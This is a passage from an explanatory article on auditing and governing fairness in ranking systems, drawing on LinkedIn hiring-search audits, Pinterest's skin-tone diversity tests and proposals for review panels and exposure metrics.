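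An independent audit suggests that the 2018 result no longer describes the recruiter search. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026), Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected results for 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, and inferred candidates' gender mostly from their first names. In nearly every search where they could retrieve most of the candidate pool, women were under-represented in the top 25. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the imbalance was significantly worse than LinkedIn's published figure. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or 50.

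The 2018 rule would have kept women within one place of their due share in the top 25. LinkedIn may have changed the rule, or the auditors' cheaper version of the tool may work differently. The auditors may also have misjudged the candidate pool, since they could see only people within three connections of their account. They did not have enough access to the system to tell which explanation was right.

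LinkedIn has since reported tests for racial disparities, although only about 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses members' surnames and locations to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. One team handles these estimates, another holds the ranking scores and outcomes, and encryption lets them compute group totals without showing each other individual records.

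Two ranking systems showed no significant racial disparity, but the test could have missed a real disparity. It estimates race from names and locations, which reveal little about many people's race, and this pulls the measured gaps towards zero. It also passes a system if the groups' confidence intervals overlap, which can happen even when the difference is statistically significant. And it leaves out everyone outside the US and, because of privacy laws, residents of some states.

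### Pinterest's skin-tone tests

Pinterest's goal was to show a range of skin tones near the top of fashion and beauty results. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) reports that the company chose where to apply this using user feedback, user research and searches in which people had added words for skin tone. Its first method picked images from each of four skin-tone ranges in turn. In a five-week search test in 2020, this raised the diversity metric by 250% and increased engagement. In a ten-week test on related products, diversity rose by 270% and engagement didn't change.

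Pinterest supplemented these numbers with human review. Staff from varied backgrounds compared lists side by side, and professional raters judged whether the results were still relevant. Before launching in other countries, the company also asked its internationalisation team to assess the results there.

In 2022 Pinterest tested a new method for recommending related products that balanced variety against predicted usefulness. Compared with the earlier method of taking turns, it slightly reduced diversity, but the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%, clicks and saves rose by more than 5%, and Pinterest adopted it. The earlier method had seemed to have no downside compared with no intervention, but it produced less engagement than the slightly less diverse alternative, so a neutral A/B test doesn't prove that there is no trade-off.

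The metric also describes the people in the images rather than those who posted them. It suits the goal of helping users feel represented, but Pinterest would need a separate measure to know whether creators with darker skin gained exposure.

### Deciding when to reopen the goal

Shah compares fairness to taxation, where people's views change and governments keep revising the rules. A platform should decide before launch what would make it reconsider its goal, because once results arrive, each side can pick the evidence that suits it.

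Testing and revising the goal requires records from every stage. For hiring, *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) suggests measuring who is in the candidate pool, how much exposure the ranking gives each group, and who is selected. A lending site could log which loans it lists, how much exposure they get, and how long they take to fund or whether they expire. It should also record why it chose the goal, who objected, and when the ranking changed. An engineer in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* could find old fairness code but didn't know whether it was safe to reuse, because there were no documents explaining its context.

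Organisations that buy their software may not have these records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses another company's search and shortlisting platform. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, although the sample was small. The agency lacked key information about how the software matched people to jobs, which would make it hard to trace the cause of such a gap. Buyers should secure access to this information in the contract.

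Engineers can check the fairness metrics every week, but they shouldn't be the only reviewers. A panel that includes affected people, and at least one member independent of the company, could meet twice a year and have the authority to suspend a ranking change. The company also needs a deadline for responding to the panel, because engineers busy keeping a service running may put off fairness problems.

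The table shows how a lending site might respond to different warning signs.

| Warning sign | What to reconsider | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure falls below the threshold | The ranking | Repair it and keep the goal |
| Exposure meets the threshold, but stalled loans still expire | The metric | Measure funding as well |
| The metric is on target, but complaints persist | The definition | Interview those who complain, and check top positions separately |
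| The metric improves while members of the group leave | Who is counted | Include those who left |
| The law changes, or stakeholders no longer want the same thing | The goal | Reopen the negotiation |

Complaints are a reason to investigate the fairness definition, but they alone don't prove it is wrong. For instance, a metric averaged over the top 100 candidates could look fine even if no women appeared on the first page.

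People can contest a ranking only if they know something about how it treats them. A lending partner could receive a monthly report on how often its loans appeared, compared with similar loans. If the partner objected, a staff member would have to reply with reasons by a fixed date, and the partner could appeal to the panel. If several appeals about the same problem succeeded, the panel would discuss the goal at its next meeting. Outside researchers need access too. Behzad and colleagues worked without LinkedIn's permission, using a type of account that costs $170 a month and shows at most 2,000 candidates a day.

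Companies can also use revision to weaken a goal that has become expensive. Both lowering and raising the threshold should therefore require the panel's approval, and the platform should keep publishing the old metric for a year after any change.

### People the data no longer include

Fairness measurements can unintentionally leave out a group. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues explain that if members of a group rarely use LinkedIn, the system has little record of their success and gives them scores near zero. Those scores match the recorded outcomes, so the system can meet its fairness standard even when a highly qualified member of the group goes unseen.

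One proposal is to set aside a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who may be qualified but have too little data in the system. If some of them do well, the model learns to recommend them in ordinary sessions. In the proposal's example, a list that starts with 75% men and 25% women gradually becomes more balanced. But if it settled at 70% men and 30% women, the company wouldn't know whether the model had found all the qualified women or was still failing to recognise some. To find out, the company could raise women's scores slightly and check whether the additional women recommended did as well as the model's other choices.

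This approach can't reach people who have closed their accounts, and their departure can improve the metric, as in the dating-app example. A platform should keep counting everyone who had an account when it adopted the goal. Suppose 400 of a marketplace's 1,000 new sellers quit, and the remaining 600 get as much exposure on average as established sellers. The usual ratio of new to established sellers' average exposure would be 1.0, but it would fall to 0.6 if those who quit were counted as having no exposure. Some will have left for unrelated reasons, so the marketplace should compare their departure rate with that of established sellers.
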